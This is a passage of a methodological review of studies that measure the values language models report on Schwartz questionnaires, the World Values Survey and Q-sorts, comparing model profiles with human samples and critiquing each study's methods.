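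Centring also affects the correlations between values, because each person's 19 centred scores in the PVQ-RR add up to zero and a high score on one value has to be offset by lower scores on others. If the ratings of k values were uncorrelated and had equal variance, centring alone would make each pair correlate at −1/(k − 1), which is about −0.11 for ten values and −0.06 for 19. A weak negative correlation between two centred scores is therefore not evidence that the values conflict. Raw ratings have the opposite problem. In Borg and Bardi's first five samples, 76% to 100% of the correlations among the ten values were positive, largely because people who rate one value highly tend to rate the others highly too.

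Schwartz's circle of values describes a pattern across a population, and it need not hold for each person. It implies that people who give power more weight than others do tend to give benevolence less. One person may still rank both near the top, and the theory gives no reason to call their answers incoherent. Their questionnaire gives only one score for each value, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation between power and benevolence. This makes the standard test awkward to apply to a single language model.

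Borg and Bardi use another method, called unfolding, that represents individuals more directly. It places people and values on the same map, with each person nearest to the values they rate highest. Earlier analyses of centred ratings with this method also produced circles, so the circle probably reflects something about the way many people weigh their values. But researchers still fit one map to the whole sample, and it may represent some people badly.

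### What human scores look like

People in very different countries rank the ten values in much the same order. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations with teachers from 56 nations and students from 54. Benevolence came first on average, followed by self-direction and universalism, and power came last, below tradition and stimulation. In 83% of the samples, the ratings correlated at 0.80 or more with this shared pattern.

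The newer PVQ-RR data show a similar order. Across the 49 groups, the median centred score was 0.79 for the caring part of benevolence, −0.72 for tradition, and −1.33 and −1.40 for the two kinds of power. A language model that ranks benevolence first and power last is therefore giving a typical human answer.

Comparing the sizes of scores is riskier than comparing their order. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that the questionnaire measured nearly all the values in the same way across the 49 groups, which allows researchers to compare priorities and correlations. But two groups with equally strong values might give different ratings, so a difference between their averages may not reflect a difference in values. Schwartz and Cieciuch declined to publish norms for this reason, and because most of their samples were not representative. Comparing a model's power score with the American average raises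 the same problem.

The evidence on stability over time is less direct. In *Age and Personal Values*, Borg, Hertel and Hermann used two representative surveys and found largely the same circular structure of values at different ages, although priorities differed. In European Social Survey data from 20 countries, age correlated at 0.33 with tradition and −0.37 with stimulation. Comparisons between age groups cannot show whether individuals changed or each generation started out with different values.

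Schwartz expects a person's priorities to be fairly stable but not fixed. For instance, people whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more, and Borg and Bardi cite research in which people's values changed after they moved to another culture. These gradual changes are compatible with stable commitments, but a profile that changed within an afternoon would be much harder to reconcile with them.

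Values predict behaviour only modestly. Among 2,849 adults in the Rome region, universalism correlated at −0.28 with having voted for the centre-right in 2001, and security at 0.20. A correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in votes. This is still a good result by the standards of the field, since income, education, age and gender each correlated at less than 0.08 with the vote. Correlations also cannot show that values cause behaviour. Experiments by Verplanken and Holland provide better evidence of this, because bringing a value to mind affected what people did.

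### Self-report, blurred borders and uneven reliability

One criticism of the questionnaires is that people may claim values they do not hold. Schwartz and Bardi reply that reported values are related to many kinds of behaviour, including consumer purchases, choice of medical specialty and delinquency, in countries from Brazil to China. In Finland and Israel, people with a stronger tendency to present themselves favourably did not rate values as more important. This is a fair defence of the questionnaires for people, although some of the behaviour, such as the votes in Rome, was also self-reported. It does not automatically apply to a language model whose behaviour nobody has compared with its answers.

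Critics also point out that neighbouring values are hard to tell apart. Statistical models of the 21-item version separate only seven of the ten values. Even with the PVQ-RR, the standard model separating achievement and the two kinds of power fit acceptably on all three measures in only 22 of the 49 groups, and the researchers had to adjust it for the rest. Schwartz replies that values form a continuum, so neighbours ought to overlap. This is consistent with his theory but makes it harder to refute, because both clear and blurred borders between values can count in its favour. The order of the values around the circle is a stricter test of the theory.

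Reliability varies considerably between values. The 19 values in the PVQ-RR have an average alpha of 0.70, and 15 of them passed the lenient threshold of 0.60 in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Humility averaged 0.47 and passed in only four groups, and personal security averaged 0.58. However, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* that the questionnaire measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China.

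Schwartz and colleagues explain that the older questionnaires had low reliability partly because their items were deliberately varied to cover all of each broad value. The narrower values of the PVQ-RR were meant to solve this, and mostly did. For humility, Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that researchers may have to accept an unreliable measure, but argue that it can still help to predict attitudes and behaviour. The four higher-order values are much safer to interpret, because each had an alpha above 0.70 in all 49 groups of respondents.

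## Which values do language models report?

When language models fill in Schwartz's questionnaires, they usually rank universalism, benevolence and self-direction near the top and power near the bottom. People show much the same pattern, but less strongly. The pattern appears in some of the earliest tests of language models, but a very large study from September 2026 found a different pattern using other questions.

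### GPT-3 and early ChatGPT

In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) gave GPT-3 the 21-item questionnaire from the European Social Survey. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person on a six-point scale. The researchers put each item in a separate prompt and collected up to 100 answers to it at each of 11 temperature settings. GPT-3's answers rated it as similar to almost all of the people described. Its average ratings were above 5 for nine of the ten values, including the opposed values of benevolence and power.

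The researchers then repeated the test with GPT-3's earlier answers included in each new prompt, since a person filling in a form can see their earlier answers. This time the ratings differed more between values. Universalism fell only slightly, from 5.9 to 5.4, but power fell from 5.3 to 2.9 and security from 5.9 to 2.7. Miotto and colleagues did not centre the scores, but centring would not make the two profiles agree. Relative to GPT-3's average over all the items, security was 0.4 points above in the first test and about 1.35 points below in the second. Perhaps the first few answers suggested a particular kind of respondent, such as a creative egalitarian, and GPT-3 gave later answers to match.

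The study's comparison with people is hard to trust. Its table of human averages ranks security last of the ten values, where power would be expected, and the last five figures appear to be shifted by one column.

In *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023) had ChatGPT elaborate on each of the 57 portraits in the PVQ-RR five times, rather than asking it about itself. They then counted the words in these texts that appeared in a dictionary of 1,068 value-related terms. "Danger", for example, counts towards security. The texts stayed on topic, with portraits of security producing more security words than words for any other value.

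Across all the texts, words for universalism were the most common (1,385) and words for tradition were the least common (322). Fischer and colleagues saw at most a slight lean towards universalism, and suggested it might reflect how highly people generally rate that value. The questionnaire probably also explains some of this lean. Nine of its 57 portraits describe universalism and only three describe tradition, so ChatGPT received three times as many prompts about universalism.

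### Four chatbots and 53,472 people

Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) published the first detailed comparison with people in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*. In August 2023 they gave the full PVQ-RR to Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told each chatbot that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality, and asked it to rate how well each portrait matched "the personality style the creators wanted you to have". Each chatbot completed the questionnaire ten times, in separate browser tabs, and the researchers centred the scores.

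The answers were consistent. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.92 for eight of the ten basic values, 0.87 for conformity and 0.74 for tradition. The same questionnaire has an average alpha of 0.77 in people. The two halves of each chatbot's runs also agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

These figures are less comparable with human ones than they look. The researchers calculated alpha from 40 completed questionnaires, but these came from only four chatbots. If Claude 2 rates all the stimulation portraits low every time and Bard rates them all high, alpha will be close to 1. That shows that the chatbots differed consistently from one another, but it doesn't show that the items would correlate across 40 different models.

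Hadar-Shoval and colleagues compared each chatbot's average with the median of the 49 group averages in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data from 53,472 people.

| Value | Chatbots compared with the human median |
|---|---|
| Universalism | Higher in all four |
| Self-direction | Higher in all except GPT-3.5 |
| Benevolence and conformity | Higher in some, lower in others |
| Security | Lower in all, except that GPT-3.5 was not lower on the security of society |
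| Achievement, power and face | Lower in all four |

The four chatbots' profiles also differed enough for a statistical procedure to distinguish them. The researchers described all four as liberal in a typically Western way, and worried that a conservative patient who seeks counselling from a chatbot might take its advice to be neutral.

The tests show that the chatbots differ from the human median, but so do almost all people. If one person filled in the questionnaire ten times and gave similar answers each time, the same tests would find that person significantly different from the median on most values. To show that GPT-4's profile is unusual, a researcher would have to compare it with the spread of individual people, but the published benchmark gives only the spread of the 49 group averages. The prompt also complicates the results, because a chatbot that answers it accurately is describing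 the values its developers intended, which may differ from the values it has.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues also tried to predict choices from the profiles. They wrote two dilemmas about mental health care, one setting universalism against power and the other self-direction against tradition. The four chatbots chose universalism or self-direction in all 80 answers. These choices fit their profiles, but because all four chose alike, the results can't show whether differences between their profiles predict differences in their choices. GPT-3.5, whose self-direction score was not above the human median, chose self-direction as consistently as the rest.

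### The typical profile

Two later studies used the 40-item version of the questionnaire. One of them, *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025), compared Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. All three gave high ratings to portraits of universalism and benevolence. DeepSeek rated portraits of power and achievement lower than the two American models did. The size of that difference is very uncertain, since DeepSeek's odds of giving a higher rating were plausibly anywhere from 9% to more than 99% lower.

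Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested five American and five Chinese models from 2024 and 2025. Theirs is the most careful of these questionnaire studies because they used five wordings of the prompt, ran each wording ten times and shuffled the items every time. They also gave the questionnaire to 47 people born and living in the United States.

| Study | Models | Were the scores centred? | High | Low |
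|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotto and colleagues, earlier answers visible | GPT-3 | No | Self-direction, universalism, benevolence, stimulation | Conformity, security, tradition, power |
| Hadar-Shoval and colleagues | Four from 2023 | Yes | Universalism and, in three models, self-direction | Achievement, power, face |
| Segerer | Three from 2024–25 | No, but the analysis allowed for each model's general level | Universalism and benevolence, as one group | Power and achievement, as one group, in DeepSeek |
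| Huang and colleagues | Ten from 2024–25 | Yes | Self-direction, universalism, benevolence | Power, achievement, tradition |

"High" in the second row means higher than in people, while in the other rows it means high in the model's own ranking. The distinction matters most for benevolence, which both models and people rank near the top. Some of the four chatbots of 2023 gave it more weight than people do, and others did not. The evidence that models differ from people is stronger for universalism, which all four rated above the human median, and for power, which all four rated below it.

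The studies agree less about the other values. Achievement was low in both studies that centred their scores, but close to the middle of GPT-3's ranking. GPT-3 also rated stimulation almost as high as universalism, while Huang and colleagues found little preference for it in newer models. Some of these differences may arise because Miotto and colleagues did not centre GPT-3's scores. But GPT-3 also dates from before developers trained chatbots heavily on human feedback, so the models may have changed too.

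On these questionnaires, the ten newer models answered rather like the average person, and they resembled each other much more than people do. Their average profile correlated at 0.91 with the average of the 47 Americans, which is higher than the correlation between the Americans and the international figures (0.79). Correlations between pairs of individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, whereas nearly all pairs of models correlated above 0.85. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose average correlation with the other models was 0.70.

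### World Values Survey questions for 106 models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, reached a very different conclusion using the World Values Survey instead of a Schwartz questionnaire. They put 242 of the survey's questions about religion, politics, economics and society to 106 models, 23 of them closed (available only through their developers' services) and 83 open. The survey also gave them the answers of about 95,000 people for comparison.

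Each model answered every question in each of 625 described situations. The situations combined four kinds of pressure (money, social norms, danger to the community and hierarchy), each at one of five levels of intensity. Each model received about 150,000 queries, which let the researchers treat its answers as a spread of profiles instead of a single profile.

Survey answers about religion or politics have no Schwartz scores, so the researchers had to convert them. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled every question with the Schwartz values it relates to, and a majority vote decided the final labels. Each answer then received a score from 0 to 1 on every value assigned to its question. For instance, one question asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five models linked it to stimulation and conformity, so "very important" scores 1 on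 both values and "rather important" scores 0.66.

The result for each person, and for each model in each situation, is a point in a space with ten dimensions, one per value. A country's respondents form a cloud of such points, and so do a model's answers across the 625 situations. Zhang and colleagues measured how far apart two clouds are with the 2-Wasserstein distance. Roughly speaking, it is how far the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. It has two parts:

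squared distance = squared gap between the two averages + difference in spread and shape

The two most different countries were 0.484 apart. Most models were farther than that from the country they most resembled. About 92% of the gap came from the first part of the formula, which means the models' average profiles differed from people's. The models were also less varied. Of 21 representative models, 11 had a smaller spread than any national group.

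The table shows some individual results. It uses a simpler measure of distance, from a model's average profile to the average profile of all human respondents.

| Respondent | Distance from the human average | Three highest values |
|---|---|---|
| All human respondents | – | Universalism, power, conformity |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism |
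| Kimi K2 | 0.945 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.920 | Stimulation, self-direction, achievement |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.890 | Achievement, self-direction, universalism |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | Hedonism, power, benevolence |

Nine of the 12 closed models in the study's main table had stimulation, the pursuit of excitement and novelty, as their highest value. Only Gemini had benevolence among its top three.

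Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models have an intrinsic value system. They argue that a model's answers vary with the wording and the situation, but around a centre that belongs to the model and is hard to shift with instructions. In their account, this centre forms through "value crystallization", in which training compresses the variety of human values into a narrow, idealised core outside the range of any human population. They also conclude that researchers should not use models as stand-ins for people in surveys.

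### Are these the models' own values?

The human results give the best reason to doubt the conversion. It ranks universalism, power and conformity as people's three highest values, although power comes last on Schwartz's own questionnaires. Because this error appears in the human data, it must lie in the conversion or the choice of questions. A high "stimulation" score for GPT-5 therefore need not reflect a preference for excitement, just as the high "power" score may not mean that people want power.

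The question about friends shows how this can happen. It seems to belong under benevolence, but the labelling models assigned it to stimulation and conformity, which are in opposing groups on the value circle. Anyone who cares a lot about friends therefore scores higher on both seeking novelty and not upsetting others. Zhang and colleagues treat the unanimous vote for these labels as a sign of high confidence, but five models with similar training can easily make the same mistake. They report no check of the labels against people's answers to a Schwartz questionnaire, although different labels would change both the profiles and the distances.

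The researchers also don't report centring the scores. About a quarter of the human respondents fall into a type they call the "Quiet Conformist", which scores low on all ten values. That looks more like a habit of giving low ratings than a set of priorities. Rating habits could also account for part of the gap between models and people. A model with exactly the average human priorities that scored 0.2 higher on every value would be 0.2 × √10, or 0.63, from the human average, which is more than the distance between any two countries. Huang and colleagues found that models choose higher ratings than people overall, though on a different questionnaire. The lack of centring can't explain the whole gap, because the models' highest values also differ from the human ones, but the published distances don't show how much of the gap would remain after centring.

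The human respondents simply answered a survey, while the models answered in 625 described situations that varied in hardship, danger and social pressure. If the lowest level of each pressure means that it is absent, only one situation is free of all four. Zhang and colleagues found that the descriptions of social norms significantly changed eight of the ten values and those of hierarchy changed six. An average over all the situations therefore mixes the model's usual answers with the effects of the prompts.

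Finally, a model's cloud contains many answers from one respondent, whereas a nation's cloud contains one answer from each of thousands of people. If a schoolteacher in Lyon answered the survey 625 times, her answers would also vary less than those of France as a whole, but that would not be evidence that her values had crystallised. The finding about the 11 models is therefore weak evidence about whether models are less diverse than people. To test that, a researcher would need to compare the variation between models with the variation between people, or compare a model with one person questioned repeatedly.

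The comparison with 0.484, the distance between the two most different countries, has a similar weakness, because national averages blend many different people and so lie close together. Zhang and colleagues put the average distance between individual people at 0.527, so two ordinary people typically differ more than those two countries do. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.608, is only a little unusual, and Hunyuan 7B is not unusual at all. Other models still stand out, since the 12 closed models averaged about 0.95 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro's distance was almost three times 0.527.

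The study shows that many current models answer the World Values Survey in similar ways, and that their answers are unusual among people. This is good evidence of a systematic pattern in their output, and it supports the advice against replacing survey respondents with models. The study is weak evidence about which of Schwartz's values the models favour, so where it contradicts studies that used his questionnaires, those studies deserve more trust.

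Part of the argument for an inner core rests on a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 guessed which emoji belonged to a tweet. The models often repeated a wrong guess. This was meant to show that models keep returning to the same position, but it may only show that they are bad at guessing emojis.

### Where the shared profile might come from

The simplest explanation is that models learn from what people write, and most people rank benevolence above power. The correlation of 0.91 between the average model and the average American fits this well. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which compared the morals that people and GPT-4o draw from stories, reports that cultures differ mainly in how strongly they endorse less popular values such as power. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example by training two models on texts that express different priorities and giving both the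 PVQ-RR. The explanation also doesn't account for models that put universalism higher, and power lower, than the typical person does.

Developers' later training could explain that, since it rewards answers that sound considerate. *STONIC* (2026) tested this by comparing 13 base models, which have had only pre-training, with versions tuned to follow instructions, and found almost no difference. The tuned version scored higher on benevolence in only four pairs, on universalism in five and on power in six, and the median change for each value was a hundredth of a point or less. However, these values score close to zero anyway with some of the paper's methods of obtaining answers, so the comparison could have missed a real effect.

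Zhang and colleagues did find that tuning shifts a model's profile, but not in a consistent direction. On a two-dimensional map of their results, 13 of 24 models were farther from the human average after tuning and 11 were nearer. Llama 3.1 8B's distance rose from 1.7 to 7.7, while Qwen3 4B's fell from 6.4 to 0.9. Maps of this kind distort distances, and the objections to the scoring apply here too. Still, neither study supports the common assumption that tuning gives all models the same values.

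The country where a model was developed seems to matter little. Segerer suggested that DeepSeek's low scores for power and achievement might reflect the collectivist culture behind its Chinese training data, but a comparison with only one Chinese model can't separate the effect of culture from that of DeepSeek's other characteristics. Huang and colleagues compared five Chinese and five American models and found close agreement among all of them except Gemini, which is American.

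Zhang and colleagues suggest a more theoretical cause. A large model cannot memorise everything it reads, so it has to compress its training data into general rules, and they argue that this forces many human perspectives into one. They did not test this idea separately, and their figures don't clearly support it. The closed models, which they describe as larger and more capable, gave more varied answers on average than the smaller open ones. The researchers also found that reasoning before answering changes the scores, but it raised no value by more than 0.056 on average, which is too little to produce the profile.

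A model may also choose whichever answer sounds best, as people sometimes do. Or it may be describing its role as an assistant, which could explain the low scores for power even if the model has no preference about power. DeepSeek explained its ratings to Segerer by writing that, as an AI, it had no personal goals and no wish to impress anyone. It did not reject ambition itself. Gemini also denied wanting to impress people, but it wrote that its developers do evaluate its performance, and so chose "a little like me".

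On this reading, a model may give a low score to a portrait of someone who wants to be rich only because the portrait describes a human life. No one seems to have tested this explanation experimentally. A researcher could rewrite the portraits to fit a program, replacing the wish for money and expensive possessions with a wish for more computing power or for control over other programs, and see whether the value of power still ranks last.

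## Do a model's values fit together as a person's do?

A model can rank benevolence first and power last, as most people do, and still give answers that lack the structure of human values. The value circle describes how scores on different values vary together, which averages don't capture. Two invented groups of four respondents illustrate this.

| | Group A: benevolence | Group A: power | Group B: benevolence | Group B: power |
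|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Respondent 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Respondent 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Respondent 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

In group A, the respondents who care most about other people's welfare care least about power, as Schwartz's theory predicts. In group B, those who care most about others' welfare also care most about power. A study that compared only the groups' average profiles would find no difference between them.

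Because the circle appears only across many respondents, a researcher looking for it in a single model needs many different sets of answers from that model.

### Three hundred questionnaires per prompt

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) treated each session with a model as a separate respondent. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, and two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each session, they gave the model all 57 items of the PVQ-RR in one prompt. They ran 300 sessions for each of five kinds of prompt at temperature 0, and again at 0.7.

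- The basic prompt only asked how much each person described "is like you".
- The names prompt told the model to answer as someone with a particular title and surname.
- The demographic prompt gave an age, gender, occupation and hobby.
- The persona prompt used a short character sketch that the model had written itself, such as one of a 25-year-old marketing manager called Emily.
- The value anchor told the model to answer as a person with one stated value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The wording came from a different questionnaire on the same values, so it did not repeat the items the model had to rate.

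For each set of sessions, Rozen and colleagues mapped the 19 values using the correlations between them, as researchers do for people. They then rotated and shifted this map to match the one from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 53,472 people as closely as possible. The table shows the sum of the squared distances between the two fitted maps at temperature 0.7, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Basic | Names | Demographic | Persona | Value anchor |
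|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

With the basic prompt, the models' answers did not resemble a human population's. If the researchers scaled the maps to the same size, as standard software does, 19 values placed at random would score about 0.9, so GPT-4's map was hardly better than chance. Value anchors reduced the average difference from 0.67 to about 0.15. The other three prompts averaged between 0.34 and 0.42, although GPT-4 did as well with its own character sketches as with value anchors, and Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic details.

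Gemini's answers at temperature 0 show that averages reveal little about how a model's values fit together. When Gemini answered under 300 different names, its average ranking of the values correlated at 0.84 with the human ranking, based on scores in an earlier version of the study (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024). Yet its map differed from the human map by 0.71. With value anchors, the difference fell to 0.11, although none of the six models' rankings correlated above 0.85 with the human ranking under that prompt.

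Value anchors work because a model adjusts its other ratings to fit the value it is given. A model answering as someone devoted to obeying rules gives conformity the highest score, neighbouring values such as tradition fairly high scores, and values on the far side of the circle low scores. In five of the six models, the scores fell and rose around the circle in a smooth wave. So when the researchers combined sessions with different anchors, neighbouring values correlated positively and opposing values negatively.

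Rozen and colleagues also gave the Llama models the items one at a time, and the value anchors still produced differences of only 0.14 to 0.18, so showing every item at once did not cause the earlier result.

### What the basic prompt can and can't show

The 2024 version came close to concluding from the basic prompt that models have no coherent values of their own. It stated that they "cannot be treated as 'individuals'" with a coherent set of priorities. The published version is more cautious and suggests that the answers probably reflect artefacts of the training data.

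The poor maps are weak evidence for either conclusion. With the same prompt in every session, the models gave nearly the same answers each time, and at temperature 0 some of Gemma 2 27B's value scores never changed. The correlations therefore came from small random differences between sessions. Someone who filled in the questionnaire 300 times in a week would also change some answers slightly, through carelessness or second thoughts, and Schwartz's theory doesn't predict that the correlations between those changes would arrange the values in a circle.

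People's values show a weak circular pattern when their situations differ. *Value Faces* (2026) scored the values people expressed in conversations and adjusted the scores for each participant. The correlations between values fell steadily from 0.26 for neighbouring values to −0.17 for opposing ones. A fairer test of a model without a persona would similarly compare its answers across many different conversations.

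Two other findings from the basic prompt are harder to dismiss. The models often gave different ratings to items that measure the same value. GPT-4 also ranked conformity to rules first, while people rank it 16th, and caring for close others 18th, while people rank it first. Perhaps GPT-4 ranked conformity so high because obeying rules was one of the few descriptions that suited a program. The usual profile of later models is very different, with benevolence near the top.

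### Knowledge of people or a structure of its own?

The success of value anchors has two possible explanations. A model may have learned from human writing which values tend to go together, and use this knowledge when it plays a person. Or it may be able to organise its own priorities coherently, but only after a prompt gives it a priority to start from.

Rozen and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, writing of an "implicit understanding of human value structures". The anchor named only one value, so the model had to supply the other values from what it had learned about people. In the same way, a novelist can work out that a character who loves danger will dislike rules, whatever the novelist thinks of either.

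Later research found the same ability in newer models. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being a person who cares greatly about one of the ten basic values, then gave them the 40-item questionnaire. The maps of the resulting populations matched the human map at 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Larger models were not consistently better. The match was closest when the mixture of respondents resembled a real population, in which up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. The researchers represented these people with answers the model gave without a value prompt.

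That use of unprompted answers doesn't show that the answers have the circular structure by themselves. A respondent with no strong leanings adds little to the correlations between values, and these still came mostly from the sessions with an assigned value.

The wording of the questionnaire may be enough to produce some of this structure. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) tested whether the structure of human values could be reproduced from embeddings of the PVQ-RR's items, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and reported results on a par with human data. The hardest part is reproducing the opposition between values, which requires negative correlations for pairs such as conformity and stimulation. If embeddings can do this without any respondents, a model's answers may form a circle simply because the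 model represents the meaning of the items.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) looked for Schwartz's circle of values inside language models. It compared how a model represents each value when it expresses that value by default and when a prompt asks for it. The components common to both representations formed clusters that matched Schwartz's higher-order groups, while the differences between the two representations did not form a circle. So the prompt does not seem to add the structure, since the model also uses it in its default answers.

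This still doesn't show that the model has coherent priorities of its own. It may only know how values fit together in people, as a historian may know how piety and obedience went together in a medieval monastery without being pious or obedient. The evidence so far supports this second explanation better, because nearly all of the human-like structure came from sessions in which the researcher had chosen the value.

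### Sorting 140 moral statements

On a rating scale, a model can give every attractive statement the highest rating. A method called a Q-sort prevents this by limiting how many statements can go in each position. Suppose Nadia has five statements and a board with one space marked +1, three marked 0 and one marked −1. She puts "keep your promises" in the +1 space. If she then decides that helping a neighbour matters more, she has to move "keep your promises" down to make room.

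*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 35 people and 12 models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). The 140 statements covered topics such as caring for strangers, respecting tradition and paying workers fairly. The people sorted them into nine columns from +4 to −4, with eight statements at each end and 28 in the middle. Each model ranked all 140 from highest to lowest, and the researchers divided each ranking into columns of the same sizes. They repeated this ten times per model at each of two temperatures, which gave 240 model sorts.

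The researchers then used factor analysis to group people whose whole sorts were alike, and found three shared viewpoints.

| Label in the study | People | Among the top statements | Among the bottom statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic Protection | 22 | Honouring people who sacrificed themselves for the community | Civil liberties as a core task of a just society |
| Civic Decency | 8 | Free choice of partner, career and beliefs | Repaying someone who has been very generous |
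| Liberty & Accountability | 5 | Not leaving vulnerable people to suffer alone | Keeping governments from tightly controlling information |

The labels do not fit the statements. The viewpoint called "Civic Decency" is mainly about liberty, and the one called "Liberty & Accountability" is mainly about care for people in need, so the researchers may have attached the labels to the wrong groups. Such an error wouldn't change the agreement scores, but it could mislead readers about what most of the 35 people thought.

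Zheng and colleagues measured agreement by comparing two maps of the 140 statements, one based on the human viewpoints and one on a model's sorts. The table shows how closely the two maps match in the positions of the statements and in the distances between them, where 1 is a perfect match. It covers six of the models at temperature 0.

| Model | Correlation between repeated sorts | Match of positions | Match of distances |
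|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.372 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.371 | 0.176 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 | 0.277 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.186 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.065 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | Undefined | Undefined |

No model came close to the human pattern, and newer models were not consistently better. Even the highest scores, 0.372 and 0.176, are low, especially since rotating the maps to fit would make the positions in two unrelated maps match slightly better than zero.

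But the human map shows how different people's viewpoints are organised, while a model's map shows how its own answers change from one run to the next. Rozen and colleagues' basic prompt has the same problem. It also has the odd result that a model with perfectly steady priorities cannot get a score, while the model with the least consistent sorts gets the highest one.

Zheng and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that avoids this problem. They averaged each model's sorts at each temperature and correlated the result with whichever of the three human viewpoints it resembled most. The median correlation was 0.143 and the highest was 0.332. With 140 statements, unrelated rankings would correlate between −0.17 and 0.17 about 95% of the time, so the typical model's ranking had no clear relation to any of the human ones.

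The study's most important result may be that rewording the prompt greatly changed how GPT-5.1 ordered the statements. The researchers ran each wording three times, and the average orders for the two wordings correlated at only 0.099 at temperature 0 and 0.302 at 0.7. Given how much GPT-5.1's sorts varied from run to run, the correlation at temperature 0 should have been about 0.73 if the wording made no difference. GPT-5.1 therefore had no stable order of priorities among these statements, or at least couldn't produce one in this format.

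The format itself is demanding because it requires keeping track of 140 statements while ranking them in one answer. People took a median of 44 minutes to complete their sorts. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B produced exactly the same order in all ten runs at both temperatures. This may reflect very consistent judgments of the statements, or a simple rule such as copying the order of the list. Zheng and colleagues do not report shuffling the statements, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

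The choice of statements also limits the findings. Of the 140 statements, 42 concern justice and the welfare of all people, while none concern stimulation, humility or control over resources. The sorts therefore provide little evidence about the conflict between caring for others and seeking power. Most people would agree with nearly all of the statements, yet everyone had to put 56 of them in the negative columns, whose labels ran from "slightly unimportant" to "extremely unacceptable". The order of the lowest-ranked statements is probably partly arbitrary, for people as well as models.

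### Can models tell the values apart?

A model's answers could lack structure because it doesn't recognise the values. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise them in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, using 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten basic values. One self-direction text stated that people must study and gain knowledge independently. Each model received the names of the values, without definitions, and ranked the three that best fitted each text.

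The 20 models with reliable output ranked the correct value first 68.3% of the time and in their top three 89.2% of the time, compared with 10% and 30% for random guessing. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, ranked it first 85.9% of the time. The 12 human annotators, who had a guide with definitions, chose the correct value 78.1% of the time. Two people who read the same text agreed only 62.4% of the time, so some of the models' errors were reasonable alternative readings.

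When models mislabelled a value, they tended to choose one close to it on Schwartz's circle. They chose a neighbouring value in 50.9% of errors, compared with 24.4% expected by chance given how much they overused certain labels. They chose an opposing value in 6.4%, compared with an expected 10.8%. This fits the evidence from value anchors that models have learned roughly how human values are arranged.

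The models confused some values mainly in one direction. They labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. For instance, they could interpret a demand for equal access to a service as kindness. They also tended to mistake security for power, reading protective actions as attempts to dominate.

Mistaking one value for its neighbour can still distort a profile, because some neighbouring values, such as security and power, belong to different higher-order groups. Of the errors, 55.5% confused values from different groups, and together they overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points. Studies that use models to label the values in other material, as Zhang and colleagues did with the questions of the World Values Survey, could have the same problem.

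Everyday texts would probably be harder, because Chetvergov and colleagues used only texts that two other language models had labelled the same way. Those models agreed on about a third of the texts they both labelled, so the selection favoured clear examples, perhaps ones that are especially clear to language models. However, accuracy rose slightly, to 70.6%, on the 611 texts where both human annotators confirmed the label. Failure to recognise values therefore can't fully explain the poor maps from the basic prompt, although confusion between neighbouring values could contribute to them.

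### Values drawn from the models' own language

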